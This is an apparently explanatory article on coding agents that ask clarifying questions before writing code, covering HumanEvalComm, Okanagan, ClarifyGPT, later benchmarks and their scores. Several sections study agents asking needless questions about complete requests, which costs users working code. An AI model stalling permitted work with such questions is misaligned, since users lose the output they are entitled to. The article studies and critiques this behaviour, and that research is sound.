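# LLM coding agents that ask clarifying questions over several rounds before they deliver code

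## What goes wrong when code is written from an incomplete request

Large language models can write computer programs from descriptions in ordinary language. In single-shot generation, the simplest arrangement, the model gets one request and returns code, and it cannot ask questions. A coding agent is the same kind of model inside a scaffold, a fixed program of prompts, tools and steps that lets it read files, run what it has written and revise the result. *A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a bare model as giving one passive response, whereas an agent plans, acts, observes and adjusts. Some agents also use a clarification loop, in which they ask the user about gaps in the request, get answers, and then write or rewrite the code. One question message and its answer make up a round, and an agent may go through many rounds before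 it delivers anything.

A model that generates code in a single shot has to decide whatever the request leaves open. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks for a function to sort a list but does not specify the order. The code must sort in either ascending or descending order, so the model has to pick one. According to Mu and colleagues, models rarely ask in such cases. They write the program without telling the user about the choice. The guess is often fine, since most people who want a sorted list want it ascending and would find a question about it annoying, but it causes harm when the user wanted something else. A request that lacks information needed to build what the user wants is underspecified, and a wish that the request does not state is a hidden requirement.

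### Three defects in one small function

*HumanEvalComm* (Wu and Fard, 2024) is a benchmark of deliberately damaged programming problems. It uses three categories of flaw from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with finding out and writing down what a program should do. A request is ambiguous if a statement in it can have more than one meaning, inconsistent if its statements conflict, and incomplete if a concept or condition is missing.

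Wu and Fard illustrate this with problem 42 of HumanEval, a widely used set of Python exercises. The original request is for a function, incr_list, that returns a list with every element increased by 1, and it includes two worked examples. Wu and Fard rewrote the request by hand in several ways, but the correct program adds 1 in every version.

| Version | Wording of the request | Result shown for the list [1, 2, 3] |
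|---|---|---|
| Original | "incremented by 1" | [2, 3, 4] |
| Ambiguous | "incremented by a number" | [2, 3, 4] |
| Incomplete | "incremented", with no amount | no example |
| Inconsistent | "incremented by 1" | [3, 4, 5] |
| Ambiguous and inconsistent | "incremented by a number" | [3, 4, 5] |

The ambiguous version of problem 42 poses little difficulty. Its sentence no longer gives the number, but the examples do, so a model that reads them can write the right function without asking a question. Wu and Fard ran into this difficulty across the whole benchmark: when they shortened "sort the array descendingly" to "sort the array", the examples still showed the order. They addressed this by adding something false, as in "sort the array (descendingly or ascendingly)", but evidently did not do so in problem 42.

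The incomplete version leaves out both the number and the examples, so an agent can find out the amount to add only by asking. But programmers conventionally read "increment" as "add 1", so a model that guesses will probably guess right, and its code will then be indistinguishable from that of a model that asked.

In the inconsistent version, both examples add 2. (Wu and Fard's caption describes the examples as contradicting each other as well as the text, but they contradict only the text.) A model gets the function right only if it trusts the sentence over the examples, and nothing in the request shows which is correct. The combined version is worse because its sentence and examples agree on a function that adds 2. A careful reader would find no gap, ask nothing and deliver the wrong program. Skill at spotting defects doesn't help there, because the request differs from what the user intended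 and the agent sees only the request.

### How researchers score code

Researchers score generated programs by running them against unit tests, small checks that feed the program an input and compare what comes out with the expected result. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, explain why comparison with a model answer will not do: a great many differently written programs behave identically, and text matching cannot recognise them as equals. They use a measure called pass@k. The tester draws n programs from the model for each problem, counts the c programs that pass every test, and computes

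pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The result, averaged over all problems, estimates how often at least one of k attempts would succeed. With k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n. In plain terms, pass@1 is the share of problems for which the first submitted program passes all tests. There is no partial credit. A program that sorts the wrong way fails its problem just as a program that crashes does.

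HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues built for this purpose, has 164 hand-written problems, each with a short description and on average 7.7 tests. Problem 42 is easy enough that in 2021 Codex, OpenAI's early code model, passed it in a single attempt with probability 0.9. If a current model fails a damaged version of it, poor programming ability is unlikely to be the cause.

MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems, contains 974 short Python tasks for beginners, with three tests each. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, told the people who wrote the tasks to make each description concrete enough for a human to code "without clarifications". Some descriptions were still ambiguous, such as one that asked for a function "to count the number of squares in a rectangle". Austin and colleagues therefore edited and pruned part of the collection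 by hand. On 100 problems that appear in both versions, their model solved 63% before the editing and 79% after it. This is an early measurement of how much unclear requests reduce a model's success rate, but part of the gain may come from other repairs, since the editing also fixed odd function signatures and tests that did not match the text.

For LiveCodeBench, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) collected problems and their release dates from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, so that testers can limit a test to problems newer than a model's training data. The May 2024 version had 511 problems with about 17 tests each. Thousands of contestants had already worked through the problem statements, which tends to expose unclear wording. The team also left out problems with more than one correct answer.

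SWE-bench (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests models on existing software rather than exercises. It contains 2,294 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. The model receives the text of an issue and the whole codebase, and returns a change to the code. The resolve rate is the share of issues for which the change passes both the tests for that issue and the tests that check that nothing else broke. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 issues that human reviewers judged fair.

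### Why these tests cannot reward a question

All of these benchmarks give no credit for asking a question. Under the standard procedure nobody answers it, and a reply with only a question fails every test because it contains no program. Tuning a model to score well under these rules therefore encourages guessing.

The builders also tried to supply complete requirements. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the original issues. Three reviewers read each issue, and the most severe rating counted. By that rule, 38.3% of the issues were too underspecified to be fair, and OpenAI dropped them. In one, a user of the scikit-learn library reported that a function ignored its "copy" setting and asked whether they were missing something. To pass the hidden test, the function had to issue a warning that the setting was obsolete, in the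 exact words the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion that was not shown to the model. It makes sense to drop such an issue from a test of coding skill, but a developer given that report would ask the maintainers what they wanted, and an agent would be right to do the same.

Some task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified were still incomplete after the screening. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026, partly because models had seen the problems and solutions in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve reliably. In 18.8% of them, the tests checked for behaviour that the description never mentioned. The share for the whole benchmark is presumably lower, because the audit covered only these harder tasks. The audit also found that GPT-5.2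 solved a task from the Django web framework by remembering a required parameter, edit_only, from Django's published release notes. The description did not explicitly call for that parameter, and the model did not ask about it. Remembering such details raises a benchmark score, but a model can't use them to work out what a new client wants.

To test clarifying questions, a benchmark needs requests with known gaps and someone to answer. *CONTRA* (2026) tests a method for choosing questions, using a benchmark called ClarifyCodeBench. Its underspecified tasks come with stored key questions and answers. A key question is one marked in advance as necessary to recover a hidden requirement. The experiments use 419 underspecified tasks and 80 complete ones. An agent's precision is the share of its questions that match a key question not yet asked, and asking about a complete task lowers that precision.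 *SWE-Clar* (2026) has agents build new software for a simulated client. Over 100 tasks, it reports separate figures for passing the acceptance tests and for clarifying the requirements.

### The parts of a clarification loop

A full loop has five steps. The agent first detects a gap in the request that matters for the program. It then asks about the gap, for example whether the sorting function should use ascending or descending order. A person answers, or in most experiments a simulated user, which is a language model that has been given the full requirements. The agent uses the answer to write the code or to change code it has already written. Finally, it decides whether to start another round or deliver the code.

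Each step depends on the one before it. The agent cannot ask about a gap it overlooks, and a good answer is wasted if the agent ignores it when rewriting the code. It is also hard for the agent to decide when to stop asking, because it cannot be sure it has found every gap. It can stop too early and guess the rest, or go on to ask unnecessary questions about requests that were already complete or things it could have found out itself.

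Models could use answers from people before anyone had them ask questions. In 2021 Austin and colleagues let people comment in plain language on a model's faulty programs, either to correct errors or to clarify the original request. The share of problems solved rose from 30% without comments to 65% after four turns of dialogue. In that experiment, people found all the problems themselves by looking at the faulty code, then explained them to the model.

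### First attempts to make the model ask

The developer Anton Osika released GPT-Engineer in June 2023. The user described a piece of software, and GPT-4 asked questions about it and then wrote the whole codebase. The Decoder's *Text to Code Base* reported that the program quickly gained more than 26,000 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark.

The instructions in GPT-Engineer's *Preprompts* tell the model to list the unclear areas in very short bullet points, pick one question and wait for the user's answer. GPT-Engineer's *Source code for gpt_engineer.tools.custom_steps* shows that after each answer, the program asks the model whether anything else is unclear. The loop ends when the model's reply begins with the letters "no", as "Nothing to clarify" does, and the code sets no limit on the number of rounds. The user can stop the questions by typing "c". The program then tells the model to make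 its own assumptions and state them explicitly, so the model is still guessing, but the user can see the guesses.

GPT-Engineer had no separate step to detect whether a request needed clarification. In the default sequence listed in its *Steps Module*, every run began with clarification, however clear the request. Mu and colleagues objected that this annoys users whose requests were complete and may even lead to incorrect code. The model could reply that nothing needed clarifying, but a model told to look for unclear points will presumably find some. The "benchmark" configuration in the same list omits the clarification step.

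*Large Language Models Should Ask Clarifying Questions to Increase Confidence in Generated Code* (Wu, December 2023) proposes dividing the work between two models. One, the coder, writes a first version. The other, the communicator, reads the request and the code and asks the user about parts that seem uncertain. The coder revises the code using the answers, and the cycle repeats until a condition that Wu does not specify is met. Asking after a first draft helps because the draft shows choices that the request left unstated. In Wu's example, the user requests a function that returns the n-th Fibonacci number, and the first draft returns 0 for negative input, a case the request did not mention. The communicator asks about it, and the coder changes the function based on the user's answer.

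The same example shows how easily such a model asks too many questions. The communicator produced more than twenty, under fifteen headings, in response to a request of about a dozen words. They covered topics including concurrency, security and how the user planned to deploy the function. Wu ran only one round on this one example and took no measurements. Wu calls for a benchmark of problem descriptions with critical information hidden, and for ways to tune how much a model asks. ClarifyGPT, published two months earlier, questioned users only if several programs written from the same request behaved differently, which was meant to spare users whose requests were complete. Wu and Fard then built the benchmark, HumanEvalComm, and used it to test Okanagan, an agent that drafts code, asks questions about the draft and rewrites it.

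## A three-round agent that writes code, asks and rewrites

Wu and Fard describe Okanagan and their benchmark in *Benchmarking the Communication Competence of Code Generation for LLMs and LLM Agent* (2024), later published in ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology. They observe that the best software engineers often ask clarifying questions about what the client wants and about the solution they have in mind, so they argue that a model that writes code should do the same.

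A full run has three steps:

1. The model receives the request, defects included, and writes a program.
2. The model looks for unclear points in the request and in its own program, and asks about them. If it has no questions, it returns the program and the run ends.
3. Once it has answers, the model writes the program again, using the whole conversation so far.

Wu and Fard call each of these steps a round, although the user receives only one message with questions and answers it once.

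The three steps are one configuration of a more general design. A developer can change the number of agents, the number of rounds and the action in each round. The developer can also choose between reflection, in which a model reviews its own earlier output, and debate, in which several agents criticise each other's output.

The draft is meant to expose choices that the request left open, as in Wu's two-model proposal, but it's not clear how much this helps Okanagan. The published second-round prompt has a slot for the problem description but none for the draft. Unless the draft reaches the model some other way, such as through earlier conversation, the questions depend only on the request.

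### The list-increment request, step by step

Okanagan might handle the incomplete version of problem 42, which gives neither an amount nor an example, as follows. In round 1 the model follows convention and writes a function that returns `[x + 1 for x in l]`. In round 2 it notices that the amount is missing and asks how much to add to each element. The answer, taken from the original problem, is 1. In round 3 the model writes the same function again.

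The agent asked the right question, but it made no difference because the first draft would have passed the tests anyway. If the user had wanted to add 2, the same question would have led the agent to correct the program.

The agent has more to gain on the inconsistent version, where the sentence adds 1 and the examples add 2. A model that follows the examples writes the wrong function in round 1, but it can fix the function in round 3 if it first asks whether the sentence or the examples are right.

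### How HumanEvalComm scores an agent

HumanEvalComm contains 762 altered problems in six categories: ambiguous, inconsistent, incomplete, and the three pairs of these defects. Wu and Fard made the alterations by hand. Each of the 164 HumanEval problems appears once with each single defect, which accounts for 492 of the 762. The other 270 have two defects.

In the code repository that Wu and Fard published, the model first responds to the altered problem. An evaluator, also a language model, then grades and answers any questions in that response. Wu and Fard had people audit these answers. The model receives the answers and gives a second response, and a script extracts the code and runs the tests.

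The communication rate is the share of first responses that ask questions instead of returning code. The good question rate is the share of first responses with questions that the evaluator grades as good. For Okanagan, the first response is the output of round 2, since the user never sees the draft from round 1. Pass@1 measures the final code, and the test pass rate gives partial credit for programs that pass some of their tests.

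The plain models that Wu and Fard compared with Okanagan could also reply to a request with questions and get answers from the same evaluator, so the comparison is not strictly between a clarification loop and single-shot generation. Okanagan adds a separate step for asking questions. Without that step, more than 60% of the plain models' responses to defective requests were code.

### More questions and somewhat better code

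The main results are for a January 2024 version of ChatGPT 3.5. They are now dated, and the absolute scores don't show how well current models perform, but comparisons between the scores are still instructive.

| Measure | ChatGPT 3.5 alone | Okanagan with ChatGPT 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Communication rate, defective requests | 14.21% | 72.73% |
| Good question rate, defective requests | 13.43% | 52.24% |
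| Pass@1, defective requests | 31.34% | 39.62% |
| Pass@1, complete requests | 65.58% | 27.45% |

Okanagan's separate question step made ChatGPT 3.5 ask about five times as often on defective requests, but the questions were worse on average. The evaluator graded about 95% of the plain model's question messages as good (13.43 out of 14.21), compared with about 72% of Okanagan's. This would make sense if the plain model asked questions only when a defect was obvious, while Okanagan pushed it to ask about nearly every request.

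The improvement in the code was much smaller than the increase in questions. Over 762 problems, the percentages amount to roughly 446 more question messages and 63 more passing programs, or one extra success for every seven extra messages. The defects lowered ChatGPT 3.5's pass@1 by about 34 points, and the loop recovered about 8 of them, or a quarter.

Some of the remaining three quarters must come from questions that missed the defect, and some from answers the model misread or failed to use. The benchmark may also be partly responsible, since a good question doesn't improve the result when a conventional guess already passes, as in the incomplete version of problem 42. Memorization could have the same effect, because HumanEval had been public since 2021 and a model that saw the original problem in training can reproduce the right program from a damaged description.

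The losses come from more than one kind of defect. For most models, pass@1 fell by a relative 35% to 52% when the original requests were replaced with defective ones, with ChatGPT 3.5 at the upper end of that range. Wu and Fard tested the drops within each category of defect, and more than three quarters of them were statistically significant. An agent that could handle only missing information, for example, would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

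### A model that the loop made worse

Wu and Fard also ran Okanagan with DeepSeek Coder, a small open model specialised in programming. Its pass@1 on defective requests fell from 45.68% when the model ran alone to 38.06% in Okanagan's loop, a drop almost as large as ChatGPT's gain.

So the same procedure helped ChatGPT 3.5 and hurt DeepSeek Coder, though two runs can't establish why. Okanagan scored 39.62% with ChatGPT 3.5 and 38.06% with DeepSeek Coder, although the two models were 14 points apart on their own. Something the two runs shared, perhaps the prompts or the evaluator's answers, seems to have affected the final scores more than the choice of model did. DeepSeek Coder, the smaller model, may also have lost track of the request in a longer conversation. Either way, DeepSeek Coder alone beat both versions of Okanagan, so anyone choosing between a better model and a better procedure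 in 2024 would have done better with the better model.

### Rewording the prompt worked at least as well

A further test by Wu and Fard casts doubt on whether even ChatGPT 3.5 needed the three steps. They left out the agent and changed only the wording of the plain model's prompt. One of the new wordings raised pass@1 on defective requests from 31.34% to 41.12%, 1.5 points above Okanagan.

A lead of 1.5 points is too small to show that the prompt is better, but it weakens the case for drafting first. If a model can do as well with only a change to its instructions, then most of Okanagan's gain probably came from getting the model to ask questions, and little from having it write a program beforehand. The prompt also takes less compute, since the model doesn't write a draft that it may throw away.

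Multi-step procedures without a question step did not improve communication. AgentCoder, a system from 2023, has one agent write code, another design tests and a third run them. The first agent revises its code when a test fails. When Wu and Fard tried AgentCoder on the altered problems, it asked no questions.

AgentCoder's test designer reads the same defective request as its programmer. If the examples in the request add 2, the programmer is likely to write a function that adds 2, and the test designer is likely to write tests that check for that. The tests then pass despite the error. Running code against self-made tests can catch programming mistakes, but it can't recover a requirement missing from the request, so someone outside the system has to supply it.

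### What happened with complete requests

The worst result in the table is for the original HumanEval problems, which have no deliberate defects. Okanagan's pass@1 on them was 27.45%, compared with 65.58% for ChatGPT 3.5 alone. The agent asked needless questions, and opening with a question counted as a failure.

Okanagan asked questions about roughly 58% of complete requests. This estimate assumes that when it returned code for a complete request, the code was as good as ChatGPT's usual work, which means it returned code for about 42% of them (27.45 divided by 65.58). If it tended to ask about the harder problems, the true share that drew questions was higher than 58%. It asked about 72.73% of defective requests, which suggests that it barely distinguished requests that needed a question from requests that did not.

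Whether such an agent is worth using depends on how many requests are defective. Call that share p. For defective requests the loop gains 39.62 − 31.34 = 8.28 points, and for complete ones it loses 65.58 − 27.45 = 38.13 points. The two balance when

8.28 × p = 38.13 × (1 − p), so p = 38.13 / (38.13 + 8.28) ≈ 0.82.

Under this scoring, the loop raises the pass rate only if more than about 82% of requests are defective. Few users are likely to be vague that often. OpenAI's reviewers judged 38.3% of the SWE-bench issues they read too underspecified to be fair, though this is only a rough guide because those tasks are larger than HumanEval's. At that rate, ChatGPT 3.5 alone would pass about 52% of the time and Okanagan about 32%.

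However, the scoring is harsh. In Wu and Fard's repository, the evaluator answers questions and the model responds a second time only for HumanEvalComm problems. For the original problems, the script runs the tests right after the first response. An agent that asks a question about a complete request therefore gets no reply and never reaches round 3, so there is no program to test.

A real user who had asked for a list with every element increased by 1, and was then asked what should happen with an empty list, would have replied that an empty list is fine or that they don't care. The agent would then deliver its code, and the user would have lost only a minute and perhaps some patience.

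Okanagan had also already drafted a program in round 1, from a complete request, and there is no reason to think its drafts were much worse than ChatGPT's usual code. These drafts did not count toward its score. An agent that showed its draft along with its questions would have kept most of the 65.58%, even if nobody answered.

The break-even point depends on how much needless questions hurt the results. If the loop lost only 5 points on complete requests, it would break even when 38% of requests were defective. With a loss of 2 points, it would break even at 19%. These losses are hypothetical, and this experiment can't establish the true one. It need not be zero, because a model can break a correct program by rewriting it after a needless question.

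The harsh rule is about right in some settings. If a developer starts an agent in the evening and finds a question instead of a program in the morning, a night of working time is lost. The rule also suits an automated pipeline, where nobody can answer a question. For these uses, a 27.45% success rate on complete requests would describe Okanagan's performance fairly and would be a good reason not to deploy it.

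### Later benchmarks and newer models

Later work still damages good problems on purpose but measures different things. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) credit HumanEvalComm with pioneering the method but object that it mostly records whether a model asks questions and whether its final code is correct. An agent can do well on both and still wear the user out with a string of vague questions.

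Their own benchmark starts from 150 HumanEval problems and 600 from LiveCodeBench. GPT-4o rewrote each one in three ways: it removed the goal, removed technical conditions, or replaced a precise term with a vague one. Three senior engineers checked the results and had about 12% of them discarded or rewritten. The benchmark has no inconsistent requests, which an agent can detect only by comparing one part of the text with another.

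Eleven agents based on models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the test. The best of them, GPT5-Coder, identified 66% of the missing technical conditions in its first reply and 95% by the end of a longer dialogue. An agent with Okanagan's design asks only once, so the difference hints at how much it would miss, though the scripted user in these dialogues could also volunteer information. Li and colleagues also recorded the turn at which each condition came out, which averaged 1.5 for GPT5-Coder and 2.4 for Qwen2.5-Coder. Most of the agents had particular trouble with vague terms.

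These models ask much better questions than ChatGPT 3.5 did, but *ClarifyCodeBench* (July 2026) found that current models still struggle to identify missing information and to ask effective questions about it.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) penalises needless questions without failing the agent on the whole problem. It puts three to five independent gaps into each task and scores agents with Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of recall (the share of the gaps that the agent asks about) and precision (the share of its questions that address a gap). An agent that finds all four gaps in a task but asks twelve questions, eight of them pointless, has a recall of 1 and a precision of one third, which gives a score of 0.5. Wu and Fard's rule for complete requests would have given it no credit. The paper presents Ask-F1 as the first measure to penalise excessive questions, but this overlooks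 that rule. Okanagan's 27.45% was already a penalty for such questions, though a crude one.

Okanagan failed to recognise when a request needed no question, and neither ClarEval nor HiL-Bench can test this because they include no such requests. Every request in ClarEval has a gap and every task in HiL-Bench has at least three, so an agent that always opens with a question is never wrong to do so.

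## Deciding whether a request needs a question

Okanagan asked about complete requests almost as often as about defective ones. ClarifyGPT, which Mu and colleagues published the year before, tries to avoid this by asking only when several programs written from the same request behave differently. The assumption is that the model will write programs that do the same thing when a request is clear, even if the code differs, but will interpret an unclear request differently on different attempts.

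### The disagreement test

The test has five steps:

1. The model writes some seed inputs for the requested function. The prompt asks for difficult inputs and corner cases.
2. A conventional program multiplies them. It picks an input at random, makes one small change that suits the data type, adds the result to the pool, and repeats this until the pool is large enough. A number goes up or down by 1, for example, and a list loses, repeats or gains an item.
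3. The model writes n programs from the request, with its sampling set to produce varied output.
4. The agent runs every program on every input and groups together the programs whose outputs are identical.
5. If there is only one group, the agent returns one of the programs and asks nothing. If there are more, it treats the request as ambiguous.

Mu and colleagues use a model for the first step because it can follow conditions in the request, such as that a string must contain balanced parentheses. They use mechanical changes for the second because querying a model for every input would be slow and expensive. However, these changes can break the conditions. Removing one parenthesis from a balanced string, for example, creates an input that the request never covered, and correct programs may well handle it differently from one another.

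When the programs disagree, the agent picks one at random from each group and shows them to the model along with the request. The prompt has the model first work out why the programs differ and then write questions about those differences. The user receives all the questions at once. The agent appends the questions and answers to the function's description, and the model writes the final program from the longer text. ClarifyGPT doesn't run the test again on the extended request, so it never asks a second round of questions, even if the answers leave something unclear.

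### "Sort a list" with five programs

Suppose the request is to sort a list, and the model writes five programs. Programs 1, 3 and 4 sort in ascending order, and programs 2 and 5 sort in descending order. The seed input is [3, 1, 2], and changing it produces two more lists.

| Input | Output of programs 1, 3 and 4 | Output of programs 2 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | [1, 2, 3] | [3, 2, 1] |
| [3, 1, 2, 2] | [1, 2, 2, 3] | [3, 2, 2, 1] |
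| [3] | [3] | [3] |

The first two inputs split the programs into two groups, but the third doesn't, because it is a one-item list. If the pool had contained only one-item lists, the request would have looked clear. The agent now compares, say, program 1 with program 5, finds that they differ only in sort direction, and asks whether to sort in ascending or descending order. If the user answers "ascending", the agent adds this to the description and the model writes the function again.

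The agent asked the question instead of returning an ascending sort, even though three of the five programs sorted that way. A majority among the model's own guesses shows only which reading the model is more likely to produce, and the user may want the other one.

Mu and colleagues took this request from MBPP, where the function is named comb_sort after a sorting algorithm. ChatGPT on its own sorted the list in descending order and failed the tests, even though ascending order is usual. GPT-Engineer wrote a correct program after asking five questions, one of them about the preferred programming language, although the request already contained a line of Python. ClarifyGPT needed only the question about sort direction.

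### What the questions gained

For their main experiment, Mu and colleagues used GPT-4 and 427 problems from the hand-checked part of MBPP. ClarifyGPT flagged 140 problems as ambiguous and wrote an average of 2.85 questions for each. Ten people with at least three years of Python experience answered the questions, three per problem. They could see the problem's tests, so they were better informed than many real users. Pass@1 rose from 70.96% to 80.80%. On a version of the same problems with about 100 tests each, it rose from 51.52% to 60.19%.

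The first gain is about 42 more solved problems. Almost all of them must be among the 140 flagged problems, because for the rest ClarifyGPT returned one of its ordinary samples. ClarifyGPT therefore solved one extra problem for every three or four messages that asked questions, compared with one for every seven for Okanagan, though the models and problems were different.

Mu and colleagues also ran larger experiments in which a language model answered the questions, again with access to the test cases. The table gives average pass@1 over four benchmarks: HumanEval, the checked MBPP problems, and a version of each with many more test cases.

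| Method | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-shot generation | 58.55% | 68.02% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, no questions | 61.21% | 69.78% |
| GPT-Engineer, questions on every request | 61.33% | 69.94% |
| ClarifyGPT | 67.22% | 75.75% |

GPT-Engineer's questions gained almost nothing over a prompt that only told the model to reason before writing code. Mu and colleagues attribute ClarifyGPT's lead of about six points to asking only when needed and asking more precise questions. In one of their examples, GPT-Engineer asked three useless questions about a clear request and then wrote a wrong program, although ChatGPT alone had got it right.

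The disagreement test can't explain the whole lead. ClarifyGPT's prompts normally contain three worked examples each. Without them, its average with GPT-4 was 68.59%, barely above single-shot generation and below GPT-Engineer. That version still checked whether programs disagreed, so the check apparently helped little without examples of good questions.

The test also works only on functions whose inputs a program can easily generate and whose outputs it can compare. For the published version of their paper, Mu and colleagues added tasks from CoderEval, a benchmark drawn from real Java projects, but they had to leave out 67 of its 230 tasks because the inputs were not built-in types. They also name images, files and programs that return no value as difficult cases. Much of a typical software project falls into these categories.

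### Wrong programs that agree, right requests that don't

The test measures how much the model's programs differ, not how unclear the request is. The incomplete version of problem 42 specifies only that the list elements should be "incremented", not by how much. All five programs would probably add 1, so the agent would find a single group and ask nothing. A user who wanted to add 2 would get the wrong function.

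Even when the model does consider a second reading, it may not do so often enough. If a fraction q of its programs follow the less common reading, and the samples are independent, then the probability that n programs disagree is

1 − (1 − q)^n − q^n.

With five programs and q = 0.4, as in the sorting example, this is about 91%. With q = 0.05 it is 23%, and sampling twenty programs instead of five raises it to 64%.

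But more samples also make false alarms more likely, because programs can differ because of bugs. For example, a request for a function that tells whether a year is a leap year in the Gregorian calendar needs no clarification. If one program in twenty omits the rule that years divisible by 400 are leap years, the same formula gives a 23% chance of a question with five samples and a 64% chance with twenty, provided that the inputs include a year such as 2000. The agent would then ask the user about a rule that it could have looked up.

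A question about an unambiguous problem may still improve the code, because the answer draws the model's attention to its mistake. ClarifyGPT's higher pass rate therefore does not prove that the 140 flagged problems were ambiguous. They made up a third of the collection, which is a large share given that people had already checked it by hand. However, Mu and colleagues report that a human evaluation supported their detector.

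### Disagreement on clear and ambiguous requests

In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how often both kinds of error might occur, though they didn't test ClarifyGPT. Their benchmark, Orchid, pairs 1,304 clear programming requests with four ambiguous versions of each. One version contains a word with two meanings, one has grammar that allows two readings, one contains a phrase that can be read two ways, and one lacks a necessary detail. A language model wrote the ambiguous versions, and people checked all four versions for 328 of the requests.

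Each model wrote five programs per request, which makes ten possible pairs. The conflict rate is the share of pairs in which the two programs pass different sets of tests. These are the averages for the 164 requests that come from HumanEval:

| Model | Clear requests | Ambiguous requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 5.67% | 22.07% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.83% | 17.45% |
| GPT-4 | 14.09% | 28.29% |
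| Claude 3.5 | 16.83% | 21.16% |
| CodeLlama | 23.96% | 38.61% |

Disagreement is clearly a signal of ambiguity, but a noisy one. ClarifyGPT asks a question if even one program differs, so how often it asks depends on how many requests have any conflict at all. The average conflict rates put limits on that number. If one program out of five differs from the others, four of the ten pairs conflict, so a request scores either 0 or at least 40%. GPT-4's average of 14.09% on the clear requests therefore means that between 14% and 35% of them produced some disagreement (14.09 divided by 0.4 is 35.2). The same reasoning gives between 28% and 71% for the ambiguous requests.

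By this measure, ClarifyGPT's rule would have led GPT-4 to ask about at least one in seven clear requests and to ask nothing about at least 29% of the ambiguous ones. The true rates of disagreement are probably higher for both kinds of request, because the conflict rate counts two programs as agreeing if they fail the same tests in different ways, whereas ClarifyGPT compares their outputs.

One of Orchid's requests shows why programs might agree even when a request is ambiguous. It asks for the product of a number's digits, but the original problem used only the odd digits. For 3526, the intended answer is 15, but a program that multiplies all the digits returns 180. Few programmers would multiply only the odd digits without being told to, and a model that has not memorized the problem has no more reason to.

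On another set of 164 requests, GPT-4's pass@1 fell by about 29 points when the requests became ambiguous, while its conflict rate rose by only 9 points. For many requests, GPT-4 might have made the same wrong guess each time. But no other model lost more than about 10 points, and GPT-4's loss was almost identical for all four kinds of ambiguity, so a fault in the experiment could also explain the drop.

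Yang and colleagues also tried the simplest alternative, asking the model whether a request is ambiguous, but it worked worse. Only about half of the requests that the models flagged were ambiguous. Flagging every request would have been equally precise, because half of the requests in each comparison were clear. On one set, Claude 3.5 caught every request with an ambiguous phrase, but its precision of 50.3% means that it also flagged about 99% of the clear ones. The models also often failed to identify what was ambiguous, which an agent needs to know to ask a useful question.

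All five models in the table date from 2024 or earlier. Current models make fewer programming mistakes, which should reduce false alarms, but fewer mistakes don't help when every sample makes the same conventional guess.

A newer form of the test replaces the yes-or-no decision with a score. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) also groups programs by their outputs, counting the type of error as the output if a program crashes. The score depends on each group's share of the programs (0.6 and 0.4 in the sorting example) and on how far apart the groups are. An agent could use the score to ignore a lone program that fails on one odd input but still react to programs that sort in opposite directions. The score would not show whether a large difference came from the request or from a bug.

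### Separating an unclear request from a hard task

Sampling takes a lot of compute when an agent works through many steps, since it would need several samples at each one. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) instead has the agent state its uncertainty in its normal output as two numbers, request uncertainty and action confidence. Request uncertainty is 0 if the user's goal allows exactly one correct interpretation, 0.5 if the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 if critical details are missing. Action confidence is the agent's estimate that its next action will bring it closer to the goal. With a single confidence score, a low value could mean either that the agent should ask or that it should work more carefully.

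At every step, before choosing an action, the agent rates its request uncertainty as a number and explains the rating. If the number is 0.5 or higher, the agent must ask for clarification. Both numbers and their explanations stay in the agent's history, so it can consider them later.

Matsnev tested this on online shopping and simulated household tasks, not on coding. In half of the tasks, he removed something the agent needed, such as the colour of a product or the place to put a mug. The F1 score below combines precision (the share of tasks the agent asked about that were underspecified) and recall (the share of underspecified tasks in which the agent asked). The baseline is an agent that reports a single confidence score.

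| Model | Shopping, one score | Shopping, two scores | Household, one score | Household, two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.72 |

The second score helped in nine of the ten comparisons. But an agent that asked about every task would have an F1 of 0.67, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. Only GLM-4.7 beat 0.67 on shopping, and the average with two scores on the household tasks was 0.68. Some of these agents are better than their F1 suggests. On the household tasks, GPT-5.1 was right 94% of the times it asked, although it missed about half of the underspecified tasks.

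The extra reporting also lowered the average success rate across all models and benchmarks, from 28.6% with a single score to 27.0% with two. Matsnev found that some agents spent much of their reasoning on whether the goal was clear and little on the task. They also reported more confidence in their actions than their success rates justified.

The distinction should carry over to coding. An agent writing the leap-year function could report that the task is error-prone but the request is clear, and so test its code rather than question the user. The scale would need changes, because a shopping request has a handful of attributes, while almost every software request allows more than one correct program, and most of the open details don't matter to the user. The method also wouldn't help with a shared wrong guess, since an agent that takes "increment" to mean "add 1" would report no uncertainty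 about the request.

### Noticing gaps during the work

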